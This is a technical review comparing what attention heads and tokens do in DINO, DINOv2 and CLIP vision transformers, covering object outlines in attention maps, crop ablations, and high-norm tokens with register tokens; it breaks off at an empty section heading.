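# Attention heads and tokens in self-supervised vision transformers compared with CLIP

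## How the models are built and trained

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that combine information from different squares. Training determines almost all of what each part of the network does. DINO (2021) and DINOv2 (2023), both from Meta, train such a network on images alone. CLIP (2021), from OpenAI, trains it on images with their captions.

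Researchers who examined the trained networks found parts with recognisable functions, such as attention that traces an object's outline or units whose output tracks colour. Where CLIP has a part that DINO seems to lack, captions may explain the difference, but the three methods also differ in their data, network size and exact training objective, so that explanation needs checking for each function.

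### One image through the network

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which divides an image into patches. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels becomes a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch is a list of 768 numbers (256 pixels with three colour values each). A learned matrix turns this list into a vector, and the network adds a second learned vector that depends only on the patch's position in the grid. The sum is called a patch token.

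The model also adds a class token, written [CLS], to the sequence. This token starts out the same for every image, so any information it ends up with about a particular image comes from the patches. Its final value is usually used to represent the whole image.

In the "Base" size of the network, the 197 tokens pass through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and both add their result to the tokens that came in:

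$$\hat z = z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \hat z + \text{FeedForward}(\text{LN}(\hat z))$$

LN stands for layer normalization, which first rescales each token to a standard size. Each layer adds to a token rather than overwriting it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The final class token is therefore its starting value plus everything the layers added to it. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) uses this sum to split CLIP's output into the direct contributions of single components.

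The feed-forward part works on each token separately. It expands the token's 768 entries to 3,072, pushes most negative values close to zero, and compresses the result back to 768. Each of the 3,072 intermediate values is called a neuron. Information moves between tokens only in the attention part, where 12 attention heads work in parallel.

Each head computes three short vectors from every token, with 64 entries apiece: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets how strongly the first reads from the second, and the value is what it reads. For tokens $i$ and $j$ the attention weight is

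$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

with $d = 64$ in this case. The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer for machine translation. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the products of long vectors from growing so large that a single token takes nearly all the weight. The denominator makes the weights of each reading token sum to 1, so a head has no way of reading nothing: the weight has to go somewhere. The head's result for token $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. A final matrix maps the results of all 12 heads back to 768 entries, and the layer adds them to the stream.

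Names such as ViT-B/16 give the model's size and the patch width in pixels. Small (S) has 12 layers, usually with 6 heads each, Large (L) has 24 layers with 16 heads each, and Huge (H) has 32 layers with 16 heads each. Smaller patches mean more tokens, so a photograph that becomes 197 tokens with 16-pixel patches becomes 785 with 8-pixel patches.

### What an attention map shows and leaves out

A class-token attention map shows one head's attention weights from the class token to the 196 patches, arranged on the 14 × 14 grid. These maps are easy to make and pleasant to look at, and much of what people believe about DINO is based on them.

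In the notation of Gandelsman and colleagues, a patch token $z_i$ adds $\alpha_i W_{VO} z_i$ to the class token through a given head, where $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight and the matrix $W_{VO}$ belongs to the head. An attention map shows only the weights $\alpha_i$, not the vectors $W_{VO} z_i$ that they multiply. Two heads could therefore have identical maps of the same dog even if one passes on the colour of its fur and the other its shape. A patch that is bright on the map may also add less to the class token than a dim one. If one patch has a weight of 0.5 and a vector of length 1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 20, the second adds four times as much.

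By layer 12, the token at the position of the dog's ear has been mixed with the rest of the picture 11 times, so it may hold a good deal that has nothing to do with the ear. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) give the same caution about their own method in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*. The method measures the contributions of the tokens that enter a component, not of pieces of the original image.

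### DINO

DINO is short for self-distillation with no labels. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) train two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. They take two large random crops of each image, at 224 × 224 pixels, and several small ones at 96 × 96. The large crops typically cover more than half the image. They also shift the colours, blur the crops and invert some of the tones. The student receives all the crops, while the teacher receives only the two large ones.

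Each copy feeds its final class token into a small extra network that outputs $K$ scores, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The $K$ categories have no names, and nobody assigns them a meaning. The student has to reproduce, from one crop, the probabilities that the teacher computes from a different crop of the same image. The loss is the cross-entropy $H(a,b) = -\sum_k a_k \log b_k$ between the two, summed over pairs of crops:

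$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{x \in \{x_1, x_2\}} \; \sum_{x' \neq x} H\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x),\, P_{\text{student}}(x')\big)$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the large crops and $x'$ runs over all crops. With eight small crops, there are 18 comparisons per image. A crop showing little more than a dog's ear has to produce the same output as a crop showing the whole dog.

The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights and receive no gradient from the loss. After each step they move a little towards the student's, $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda \theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1 during training. The teacher performs better than the current student throughout training, so its outputs are useful targets for the student.

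Both copies could meet the training objective by producing the same output for every image. DINO prevents this with two operations on the teacher's scores, whose effects balance each other. Centering subtracts the scores' running mean, which stops any one category from dominating for every image but, on its own, pushes the output towards equal probabilities for all categories. Sharpening divides the scores by a small number (the temperature) before the softmax, which exaggerates the differences between them but, on its own, lets one category dominate.

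Two details of the training matter for later comparisons. The loss applies only to the class token, so patch tokens learn whatever is useful to the class token. The colour shifts teach the network to ignore changes in style while keeping the content, as Scardecchia (2025) explains of such distortions in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*. Having to give the same answer whatever the tint gives the network some reason to discard colour, unrelated to the absence of captions.

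### DINOv2

*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) keeps this scheme and adds a second loss from an earlier method, iBOT. The student receives a crop with some patches hidden, the teacher receives the full crop, and the loss trains the student to match the teacher's output at each hidden position. This gives patch tokens their own training target. Removing this loss lowered the score by about 3 points on a segmentation benchmark (from 47.1 to 44.2) but by only half a point on ImageNet, the standard image classification benchmark. *DINOv2* also adds a term that spreads the representations of different images apart, changes the form of centering, and ends training with a short phase at 518 × 518 pixels.

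Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, separated these ingredients by retraining a ViT-L/16 many times on the same ImageNet images. They scored each version on nearest-neighbour classification and semantic correspondence. Nearest-neighbour classification predicts an image's label from the labels of the most similar training images. Semantic correspondence compares patch tokens to match a point on one object, such as a wing tip, to the same part of another object of the same kind.

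| Training | Classification (%) | Correspondence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO loss, two large crops only | 72.4 | 31.2 |
| DINO loss, large and small crops | 79.1 | 32.0 |
| DINO loss and masked-patch loss, all crops | 80.4 | 42.5 |
| Masked-patch loss alone | 1.8 | 6.8 |

The small crops help classification but barely help correspondence. The masked-patch loss does the reverse, and training with it alone fails completely. Since the data and architecture stay fixed, this is good evidence that the training loss alone changes what patch tokens encode, even without language supervision. The runs were short and used only ImageNet, so the effects may differ in size in the full DINOv2.

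DINOv2 was also trained on far more data. Oquab and colleagues started from 1.2 billion images crawled from the web and kept those that resembled images in existing curated datasets, which produced the 142 million images of LVD-142M. ImageNet's own images and the web images retrieved as their neighbours make up almost four fifths of it. The pipeline uses no text, and the network never saw any, but language still had some indirect influence on the data because ImageNet was assembled around a list of nouns.

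The largest DINOv2 network, ViT-g/14, has 1.1 billion parameters in 40 layers. The released Small, Base and Large networks were distilled from it. Each was trained to match the frozen ViT-g/14, without masking any patches. Studies of the heads in DINOv2 ViT-B/14, the Base network, therefore examine a distilled model.

### CLIP

CLIP has no teacher. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, train an image network and a text network side by side, on 400 million images with the text that accompanied them online. The image network can be a vision transformer, in which case a learned matrix projects its final class token into a space that images and texts share. For a batch of $N$ pairs, with image vectors $u_i$ and text vectors $w_j$, training computes all $N \times N$ similarities $s_{ij} = e^{t} \cos(u_i, w_j)$, where $t$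 is a learned scale. The loss rewards picking the right text for each image and the right image for each text:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}} \right]$$

Each CLIP training batch holds 32,768 image-caption pairs, so there are about a billion possible pairings, of which 32,768 are correct. Picking out the right caption from so many requires an image vector that encodes whatever captions tend to mention, such as the kind of object, the place, the number of people or the colour of a coat. As with DINO, the loss affects the patch tokens only through the class token.

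CLIP's only image augmentation during training is a random square crop, which leaves colours unchanged. Radford and colleagues collected image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms, with at most 20,000 pairs per term. Captions therefore affect CLIP through both the loss and the selection of images, and an experiment on the trained network cannot separate these two effects.

### Two ways of measuring

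Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a dataset and measures how much accuracy falls. This keeps what the component adds to every image and removes only what varies between images. If accuracy falls only slightly, the component may do little, or another component may hold the same information.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor trained on the frozen output of a network to test what information that output holds. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) trained probes on single tokens of DINOv2 ViT-L/14. A probe predicted the correct ImageNet class 85.6% of the time from the class token and 73.3% of the time from one patch token in the middle of the image. These results show that the tokens hold class information in a simple form, but not whether the network uses it. Accuracies from different papers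 are only roughly comparable. Oquab and colleagues, for instance, tried 52 probe settings, some of which add an average of the patch tokens to the class token, and reported the best result.

### The models side by side

DINO and CLIP at size B/16 are the closest match in architecture, with the same number of layers and heads and the same patch grid. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compares them along with four other training methods. But CLIP trained on about 300 times as many images, without DINO's colour shifts, and with a loss that pushes mismatched image-text pairs apart. DINOv2 and CLIP at size L/14 trained on datasets closer in size, but DINOv2's masked-patch loss and giant teacher model complicate the comparison.

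Retraining has not yet isolated the effect of captions either. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) trained both DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, to test register tokens (extra input tokens with no image content). They trained DINOv2 as a Large network on ImageNet-22k and OpenCLIP as a Base network on Shutterstock images. Because the two models differ in size and training images as well as in the use of captions, the experiment can show the effect of registers within each method but not the effect of captions.

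No two models in the table below differ only in whether they were trained with captions, so similarities between them are easier to interpret than differences. If a head in DINO does the same job as a head in CLIP, that job does not require captions, whatever else differs between the models. When a CLIP head has no counterpart in DINO, the cause could be the missing captions, the smaller dataset, the colour shifts or the loss. Two other comparisons narrow the possible causes a little. Differences between DINO and DINOv2 show how much can change when neither model uses captions, and a trait that CLIP shares with networks trained on plain category labels does not need full captions.

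| Model | Training signal | Data | Size and patch width | Examined by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Agreement between crops | ImageNet-1k without labels, 1.3 million images | S and B; 16 or 8 | Caron and colleagues; Walmer and colleagues; Balasubramanian and colleagues (B/16) |
| DINOv2 | Agreement between crops, masked patches | LVD-142M, 142 million images | S, B, L and g; 14 | Darcet and colleagues (g); Jiang and colleagues (L); Balasubramanian and colleagues (B) |
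| DINOv2, retrained | The same | ImageNet-22k, 14 million images | L; 14 | Darcet and colleagues |
| CLIP | Matching captions | 400 million pairs | B and L; 32, 16 or 14 | Walmer and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP | Matching captions | LAION-2B, about 2 billion pairs, or a subset | B/16, L/14 and H/14 | Gandelsman and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues (B, L); Balasubramanian and colleagues (B) |
| OpenCLIP, retrained | Matching captions | Licensed Shutterstock images and text | B; 16 | Darcet and colleagues |
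| Label-trained ViT | Category labels | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k | Mainly B; 16 | Walmer and colleagues |
| DeiT | Category labels | ImageNet-1k | B; 16 | Balasubramanian and colleagues |

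## Object outlines in the attention of DINO

In the last layer of DINO, some heads direct most of the class token's attention to the patches that an object covers. The attention map of such a head looks like a rough cut-out of the object, although DINO was trained without outlines or category names. Caron and colleagues reported this in 2021 and found that the effect is much weaker when the same architecture is trained on category labels.

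Their comparison does not include CLIP, so it does not show the effect of training with captions. Walmer and colleagues later found that the late-layer attention maps of CLIP and label-trained networks fit objects much worse than DINO's.

### Scoring a map against a true outline

Caron and colleagues scored the maps on the validation images of PASCAL VOC12, a set of everyday photographs in which people have traced the objects by hand. The test has four steps:

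1. Take one head's class-token attention map from the last layer, with the patch weights scaled to sum to 1.
2. Keep the heaviest patches that together hold 60% of the weight, and discard the rest.
3. Compare the kept patches $M$ with the true mask $T$ by their Jaccard overlap, $|M \cap T| \,/\, |M \cup T|$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no shared patches.
4. Do this for every head and report the best one.

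Suppose an image has five patches, A to E, with weights 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08. The weights of A and B add up to exactly 0.60, so these two patches form the mask. If the object covers A, B and C, the mask and the object share two of the three patches they cover between them, an overlap of 0.67. A different head that keeps B and D shares one of four patches with the object and scores 0.25. The test score for this image is 0.67, the higher of the two, while their average is 0.46.

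The 60% rule fixes how much weight is kept, but the area kept can vary a lot. If a head puts 0.7 of its weight on patch A, the rule keeps only A and the head scores 0.33, even though A lies entirely inside the object. If a head spreads its weight evenly, the rule keeps three of the five patches, whatever the image shows. An untrained network spreads its weight roughly evenly, which explains why it scores well above zero. A random 60% of the patches has an overlap of about 0.21 with an object that fills a quarter of the image.

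The results, multiplied by 100, were:

| Training | Overlap, 16-pixel patches (ViT-S/16) | Overlap, 8-pixel patches (ViT-S/8) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 45.9 | 44.7 |
| Category labels | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| None (random weights) | 22.0 | 21.8 |

DINO gains about 23 points over an untrained network, and label training gains 5 points at most. Smaller patches give a finer grid but no better overlap. (An appendix lists the same ViT-S/16 scores with a threshold of 80%, so one of the two thresholds is presumably a slip.)

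Caron and colleagues also tested the patch tokens on the video benchmark DAVIS 2017, where the task is to follow objects through a video, given their outlines in the first frame. They matched patches between consecutive frames by similarity to carry the outlines forward, with no further training. The score averages region overlap and contour accuracy. DINO scored 61.8 with ViT-S/16, 69.9 with ViT-S/8 and 71.4 with ViT-B/8, so smaller patches helped a good deal. STM, a specialised system, scored 81.8.

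The label-trained ViT-S/8 scored 66.0 on the videos, 3.9 points below DINO, while the same two networks are 21 points apart on the attention test. The two tests use different scales, so these gaps are not directly comparable. Still, the patch tokens of a label-trained network evidently keep much of the information about which patches belong together. The network's main weakness seems to be in which patches the class token attends to.

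### How far to trust the score

Step 4 needs the true mask. *Spatial Entropy as an Inductive Bias for Vision Transformers* (2022), which uses the same protocol, states that the selected head is the one that overlaps most with the ground truth. Someone with a new photograph and no mask would not know which head to pick, so 45.9 overstates how well the maps work in practice. The heads of the untrained and label-trained networks are selected the same way, so the selection probably doesn't explain the whole 18.6-point gap. But a network gains more from it if its heads differ more, which could account for part of DINO's lead.

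In *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021) ran a stricter test that used the same head of DINO ViT-S/16 for every image in the dataset. They drew a box around the object in the attention map and counted it as correct if it overlapped enough with a true box. The box was correct for 46.2% of the VOC12 images, compared with about 55% for the best earlier methods for finding objects without annotations.

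The same network did much better with their own method, LOST, which ignores the class token and compares the last layer's keys between patches. LOST starts from the patch that resembles the fewest others, on the assumption that an object covers less area than its background, and then adds patches similar to it. It found a correct box in 64.0% of the images. DINO therefore contains better information about objects than its attention maps show.

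Averaging all the heads also avoids having to choose one. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, did this for a ViT-L/16 that they trained on ImageNet with the DINOv2 method. They included register tokens because the attention maps of the published DINOv2 contain stray bright patches. They kept every patch with more than the average weight and scored 58.1 on VOC12. Their measure treats all objects as a single foreground and is not on the same scale as Caron and colleagues' 45.9, but the result shows that this method can produce a usable outline without using the true mask.

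People usually put the object in the middle of a photograph, which is a more awkward problem because a head that always attended to the middle would score fairly well without detecting anything. When Nozawa and colleagues averaged each head's attention map over the ImageNet validation set, attention in every head of their DINOv2 baseline was concentrated around the centre. A fixed preference for the centre would produce this pattern, but so would heads that follow objects which happen to be central. Caron and colleagues do not report an obvious control, which would be to score a fixed central blob against the VOC12 masks.

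Some evidence suggests that DINO's heads do more than mark the centre of the image. The label-trained network also learned from ImageNet's centred photographs, yet it scores barely above an untrained one. Caron and colleagues also show heads that mark small or partly hidden things, such as a flag and some bushes. I expect a central blob would score above the untrained network and below DINO, but nobody has published that score.

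An overlap of 46% would be poor for a segmentation system, but it is high for DINO, which is trained to match crops of an image with a loss that contains nothing about masks. The score also depends on an arbitrary 60% cut-off, applied to attention weights that vary smoothly across the image.

### Different heads on different objects

Caron and colleagues also overlaid the attention maps of several heads in different colours, using larger images that produced 3,601 tokens in ViT-S/8. In these example images, different heads marked different objects in a scene, or different parts of one object. They did not measure whether each head marks the same kind of thing across images, as it would have to if it had a fixed role.

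Later work suggests that the heads overlap considerably. In *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (2021), all six heads of a DINO network spread their attention widely, and they attended mainly to the foreground object when the query token was a background patch. The maps therefore seem to highlight whatever is prominent in the image more than they divide the scene into separate objects.

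Nozawa and colleagues likewise describe the heads of their DINOv2 baseline as often too similar, and they added two losses to make them differ. The first trains the student's output from the heads that attend most to a random box in the image to match the teacher's output for a crop of that box. The second trains the output from the heads that attend most to the area outside the box to match the teacher's output for the image with the box hidden. With both losses, the heads spread out over different locations and the VOC12 score rose from 58.1 to 60.7, but classification became slightly worse. Heads can evidently specialize more than they do under ordinary DINOv2 training.

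### What in the training produces outlines

Caron and colleagues repeated the attention test on ViT-S/16 networks trained with three other self-supervised methods. MoCo-v2 trains a network to recognise a second crop of the same image among crops of other images. BYOL trains it to predict an averaged teacher's output, and SwAV trains it to predict which learned cluster another crop belongs to. The table lists the overlap scores and nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet. For the self-supervised methods, the accuracy comes from 300-epoch runs.

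| Training | Averaged teacher | Small crops | Overlap | Nearest-neighbour accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Yes | Yes | 45.9 | 72.8 |
| DINO without small crops | Yes | No | 45.1 | 67.9 |
| BYOL | Yes | No | 47.8 | 66.6 |
| MoCo-v2 | Yes | No | 46.3 | 62.0 |
| SwAV | No | Yes | 46.8 | 64.7 |
| Category labels | No | No | 27.3 | 79.8 |

The self-supervised methods are within 3 points of each other on overlap but differ by almost 11 points on classification. DINO does not produce the best outlines among them. Training with labels gives the highest accuracy but by far the worst maps. Caron and colleagues conclude that outlines are common to self-supervised methods, while good nearest-neighbour accuracy depends on combining the averaged teacher with small crops. DINO needs its averaged teacher to train at all (accuracy falls to 0.1% without it), but SwAV produces outlines without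 one.

All four methods train a network to give matching outputs for two crops of one photograph, which may explain the attention to objects. The class token can match across crops only if it relies on things that both crops contain, and in a typical photograph that means the main object. A crop that covers more than half of a picture's area must also be more than half as wide and more than half as tall as the picture, so it always contains the centre point. Two such crops therefore both include the centre, though either can miss a given corner. Training the network to match crops could thus produce both attention to objects and a preference for the centre.

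Category labels create less pressure of this kind. A patch of fur may be enough to identify a dog's breed, so the class token need not attend to the rest of the animal. Results in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) fit this account well. A label-trained DeiT-S scored 29.2 on the overlap test, while a version still trained with labels, but with an emphasis on shape over local texture, scored 42.0, closing most of the gap to DINO.

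Architecture also affects how well attention outlines objects. In *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023) trained CRATE, a modified transformer, on category labels alone. Each of its heads uses a single matrix for queries, keys and values, so a token attends most to tokens that resemble it. CRATE-S/8 scored 23.9 on VOC12, compared with 14.1 for an ordinary ViT-S/8 trained on the same labels and 27.0 for DINO. These scores are lower than Caron and colleagues' because the scoring method treats each object category separately and uses the best head for each. Putting CRATE's attention into the ordinary ViT, with no other change, raised its score from 14.1 to 22.0.

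Training with DINO's loss does not always produce outlines, just as training with labels does not always prevent them. According to *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning*, the foreground maps disappear when DINO's loss is used to train a multi-stage transformer instead of an ordinary one.

Walmer and colleagues found that attention maps from MAE and BEiT, which are also self-supervised, fit objects about as well as DINO's. These models are trained to predict the contents of hidden patches rather than to match crops.

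### Which crops matter

In retraining experiments published in September 2026, Sunagad and colleagues found that correspondence between DINO's patch tokens barely fell without the small crops. This suggests that the correspondence comes mostly from something else, although the small crops are usually given much of the credit. Scardecchia, for instance, describes the matching of small crops to large ones as the source of semantically rich correspondences.

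They then altered the large crops and kept the DINO loss. Besides evaluating classification and correspondence, they trained a linear probe to label every patch in images from ADE20K, a segmentation benchmark with 150 categories.

| What the network had to match | Classification (%) | Correspondence (%) | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two large crops of one image | 72.4 | 31.2 | 18.2 |
| One large crop and eight small ones | 47.0 | 10.6 | 6.8 |
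| Four recoloured versions of one crop | 22.4 | 20.1 | 10.4 |
| Large crops from two images of the same category | 31.0 | 7.3 | 5.5 |

Correspondence is much worse in every altered version. Small crops cannot replace the second large one. Changing the colours without moving the crop preserves some of the structure, so the shift in position evidently contributes something that colour changes do not. In the last row, the network has to give the same output for two different dogs, which is close to what training with category labels requires, and the patch tokens lose nearly all their correspondence between parts.

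Crop size also affects the results. When both crops covered the same fixed share of the image, classification was best at 40% and correspondence at 60%. Larger crops overlap more, so this is consistent with the idea that shared content matters for the patch tokens, but does not prove it.

Sunagad and colleagues measured patch tokens but did not score class-token attention maps, so their study alone cannot explain the outlines. Caron and colleagues found that the overlap was only 0.8 points lower for DINO without small crops. Judging by both studies, neither the outlines nor the patch correspondence seems to depend much on small crops.

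### Comparison with human grouping

A hand-drawn mask records where an object ends, but not how easily people see it as one object. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues measured this ease in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (March 2026). They showed 72 students photographs with two dots and asked whether both dots lay on the same object. One dot was always at the centre of the image. The distance to the other was matched between "same" and "different" trials, so the students could not infer the answer from distance alone. The experiment used 255 images in four versions each, or 1,020 trials. The students answered correctly 90% of the time and were faster when the dots were on the same object.

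For each vision network, the researchers trained a small two-layer network on about 30,000 other dot pairs to answer the same question from the two patch tokens under the dots. A separate readout predicted the students' average reaction time on each trial. The last column below gives the correlation between predicted and real reaction times, divided by the correlation between two halves of the student group. All the vision networks are size B, and DINOv3 is Meta's successor to DINOv2.

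| Training | Large dataset | Correct answers (%) | Match with reaction times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Yes | 91.9 | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 | Yes | 89.0 | 0.77 |
| MAE | No | 80.7 | 0.74 |
| DINO | No | 76.5 | 0.71 |
| Labels, ImageNet-21k | Yes | 72.2 | 0.59 |
| Labels, ImageNet-1k | No | 70.6 | 0.59 |

Adeli and colleagues emphasise the strength of the DINO family, but the original DINO scores below MAE on both measures. DINOv2 and DINOv3 have the large leads, and they were also trained on far more images. The fairest test of the loss compares training with DINO and training with labels, both on ImageNet-1k. DINO leads by 5.9 points in accuracy and 0.12 in the match with reaction times, a real but modest advantage, much like its advantage in the DAVIS videos. The study included no CLIP model.

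They also measured how well similarity to the central patch separates the central object from its surroundings. Across nine networks, including three convolutional ones, those that separated objects better also predicted reaction times better, with a rank correlation of 0.95. In DINOv3's last layer, all 12 heads carried this information to a similar degree, which is further evidence against the idea that a few heads are dedicated to objects.

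Because a correlation across nine networks could have many causes, Adeli and colleagues retrained the last layer of the label-trained transformers to reproduce DINOv3's Gram matrix, the table of similarities between every pair of patches in an image. The match with reaction times rose from 0.59 to 0.72 for the ImageNet-21k network and from 0.59 to 0.70 for the ImageNet-1k network, and the new loss caused no change in classification accuracy. Training the networks to copy DINOv3's class token instead left the match at 0.59 and 0.58, so the more human-like grouping came with the similarities between patches.

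## High-norm tokens in DINOv2 and the register tokens that remove them

DINOv2 is much worse than DINO at finding objects without labels, even though its patch tokens match human grouping better and work well for segmentation and depth estimation. The LOST method finds a correct box in 61.9% of the VOC 2007 images with DINO's ViT-S/16, but Darcet and colleagues got only 35.3% with a DINOv2 ViT-L/14. They traced the failure to a few patch tokens whose vectors are about ten times as long as the rest. Adding register tokens (blank extra tokens) to the network's input fixed most of the problem.

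CLIP networks also have these high-norm tokens, and they appear in smaller models than in DINOv2. Yet registers do not improve object discovery with CLIP. This is probably due less to CLIP's training on captions than to which vectors Darcet and colleagues gave to LOST, the object discovery method.

### Why LOST fails on DINOv2

LOST represents each patch $p$ by a vector $f_p$, normally its keys in the last layer. Siméoni and colleagues count two patches as similar if $f_p \cdot f_q \ge 0$. The degree of a patch is the number of patches similar to it:

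$$d_p = \#\{\,q : f_p \cdot f_q \ge 0\,\}$$

LOST chooses the patch with the lowest degree as the seed. Among the 100 patches with the lowest degrees, it keeps those similar to the seed and adds up their vectors. The mask includes every patch whose dot product with this sum is at least zero. The box encloses the connected part of the mask that contains the seed, and counts as correct if its Jaccard overlap with a true box exceeds 0.5.

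LOST gives a poor result when it starts from a bad seed. For example, the 256 patches of a photograph of a dog on a lawn might include 60 of dog, 190 of ordinary lawn, and 6 lawn patches whose vectors resemble only one another. An ordinary lawn patch then has degree 190, a dog patch 60 and an odd patch 6, so LOST puts its seed on an odd lawn patch. This happens because the odd vectors point in an unusual direction. Their length alone would not cause it, because the sign of a dot product does not depend on length.

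An unsuitable similarity threshold probably does not explain DINOv2's low score, because Darcet and colleagues added a constant to the similarities to allow for differences between networks.

### Where and when high-norm tokens appear

In the output of DINOv2 ViT-g/14, most patch tokens have a norm (length) between 0 and 100, and a small separate group has much higher norms. Darcet and colleagues chose a cutoff of 150 by eye and found 2.37% of the tokens above it. That is about six of the 256 patch tokens for a 224 × 224 pixel image. DINO ViT-B/16 has no such group.

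The high-norm tokens start to stand out around layer 15 of the 40 and appear only after the first third of training. Darcet and colleagues compared six sizes of DINOv2, from Tiny to giant, and found these tokens only in the three largest (Large, Huge and giant).

The patches that later became high-norm were unusually similar to their four neighbours at the start of the network, before any attention, as patches of plain sky or wall are. They were also more often near the border of the image, probably because people tend to put the subject in the middle. At some positions, more than 20% of tokens were high-norm.

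In the official DINOv2 network, the high-norm tokens form vertical stripes when their positions are plotted over many images. During training, the code shrinks the 16 × 16 table of position vectors to 7 × 7 for the small crops, and it originally did this without antialiasing (smoothing before shrinking). Adding antialiasing removed the stripes, but the high-norm tokens still appeared.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated much of this work in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* They confirmed the findings for ViT-g but warn against treating bright spots in attention maps as proof of high-norm tokens. In the released DINOv2 Large network, they found patches that dominated the class token's attention without having an unusual norm. Darcet and colleagues, however, report high-norm tokens at that size. This may be because the released Large network was distilled from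 the giant one, while Darcet and colleagues also trained their own Large network on ImageNet-22k.

### What the tokens hold

A normal patch token holds a good deal of information about its own patch. Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes to recover a token's position in the grid and the pixels of its patch:

| Token in DINOv2 ViT-g | Position correct (%) | Average distance from true position | Pixel error |
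|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 41.7 | 0.79 | 18.38 |
| High-norm | 22.8 | 5.09 | 25.23 |

High-norm tokens have lost much of this local information, but not all of it. In the replication, the probe's predictions for high-norm tokens were off by 7.41 patches on average, compared with 14.15 for always guessing the centre of the image.

High-norm tokens hold more information about the whole image than other patch tokens do. Darcet and colleagues picked one random token of a given kind from each image and trained a classifier on these tokens. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent on seven of their 14 datasets.

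| Dataset | Class token | High-norm token | Normal patch token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 87.3 | 79.1 | 17.1 |
| Car models | 91.5 | 85.2 | 10.8 |
| Bird species | 91.3 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Scenes (SUN) | 78.6 | 78.5 | 37.7 |
| Ten broad categories (CIFAR-10) | 99.4 | 99.3 | 97.1 |
| Places (Places205) | 66.4 | 55.1 | 53.1 |
| ImageNet | 86.0 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

The advantage is largest on datasets that require fine distinctions. A single patch of fuselage is probably enough to recognise an aeroplane but seldom enough to tell one aircraft model from another. A classifier can make that finer distinction from a high-norm token almost as well as from the class token, even though the high-norm token is usually in the background.

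ImageNet looks like an exception, with high-norm tokens ahead by only 3.2 points. The replication by Baxevanakis and colleagues suggests that this small gap depends on how the probe was trained. Using 200,000 training images, they measured 68.3% accuracy for high-norm tokens, close to the original figure, and 50.0% for normal ones, a gap of about 18 points.

DINOv2 Small, which has no true high-norm tokens, served as a control. The 2% of its tokens with the largest norms scored 57.0% on ImageNet, and the rest scored 55.6%. A larger-than-average norm alone evidently does not give a token much extra information about the image.

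From these results, Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, sufficiently trained networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve global information. For example, a patch of blue sky surrounded by more blue sky can lose its content with little effect on the description of the image. The probes support the claim about storage but do not test whether other tokens retrieve what the high-norm tokens hold, and later work disputes parts of the hypothesis.

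### Adding register tokens

If the network needs somewhere to keep global information, it can have dedicated tokens for the purpose. Darcet and colleagues added $R$ register tokens to the sequence after the image had become patch tokens:

$$[\text{CLS}],\; r_1, \dots, r_R,\; z_1, \dots, z_N$$

Each register begins as a learned vector that is the same for every image and passes through all the layers like any other token. The network discards its final output, so a register can affect the training loss only by influencing the class and patch tokens through attention. The idea came from the Memory Transformer, a 2020 model for machine translation.

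Four registers lengthen a 257-token sequence by 1.6%, and Darcet and colleagues measured less than 2% more computation. Sixteen registers increase computation by about 6%.

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" compares DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models trained with and without registers. DeiT-III trains vision transformers on category labels. Adding registers removed the high-norm patch tokens in all three. In DINOv2, the high norms moved to the registers.

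The global information held in high-norm patches also moved to the registers. In a DINOv2 network without registers, a probe identified aircraft models with 73.3% accuracy from a high-norm patch. In a network with one register, the accuracy from that register was 71.1%. Normal patch tokens hardly changed, with a probe predicting their position correctly 66.3% of the time without registers and 65.8% with four. Registers therefore restore the small share of patches that would otherwise have lost their local content, but they do not seem to improve the typical patch token.

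### Results with and without registers

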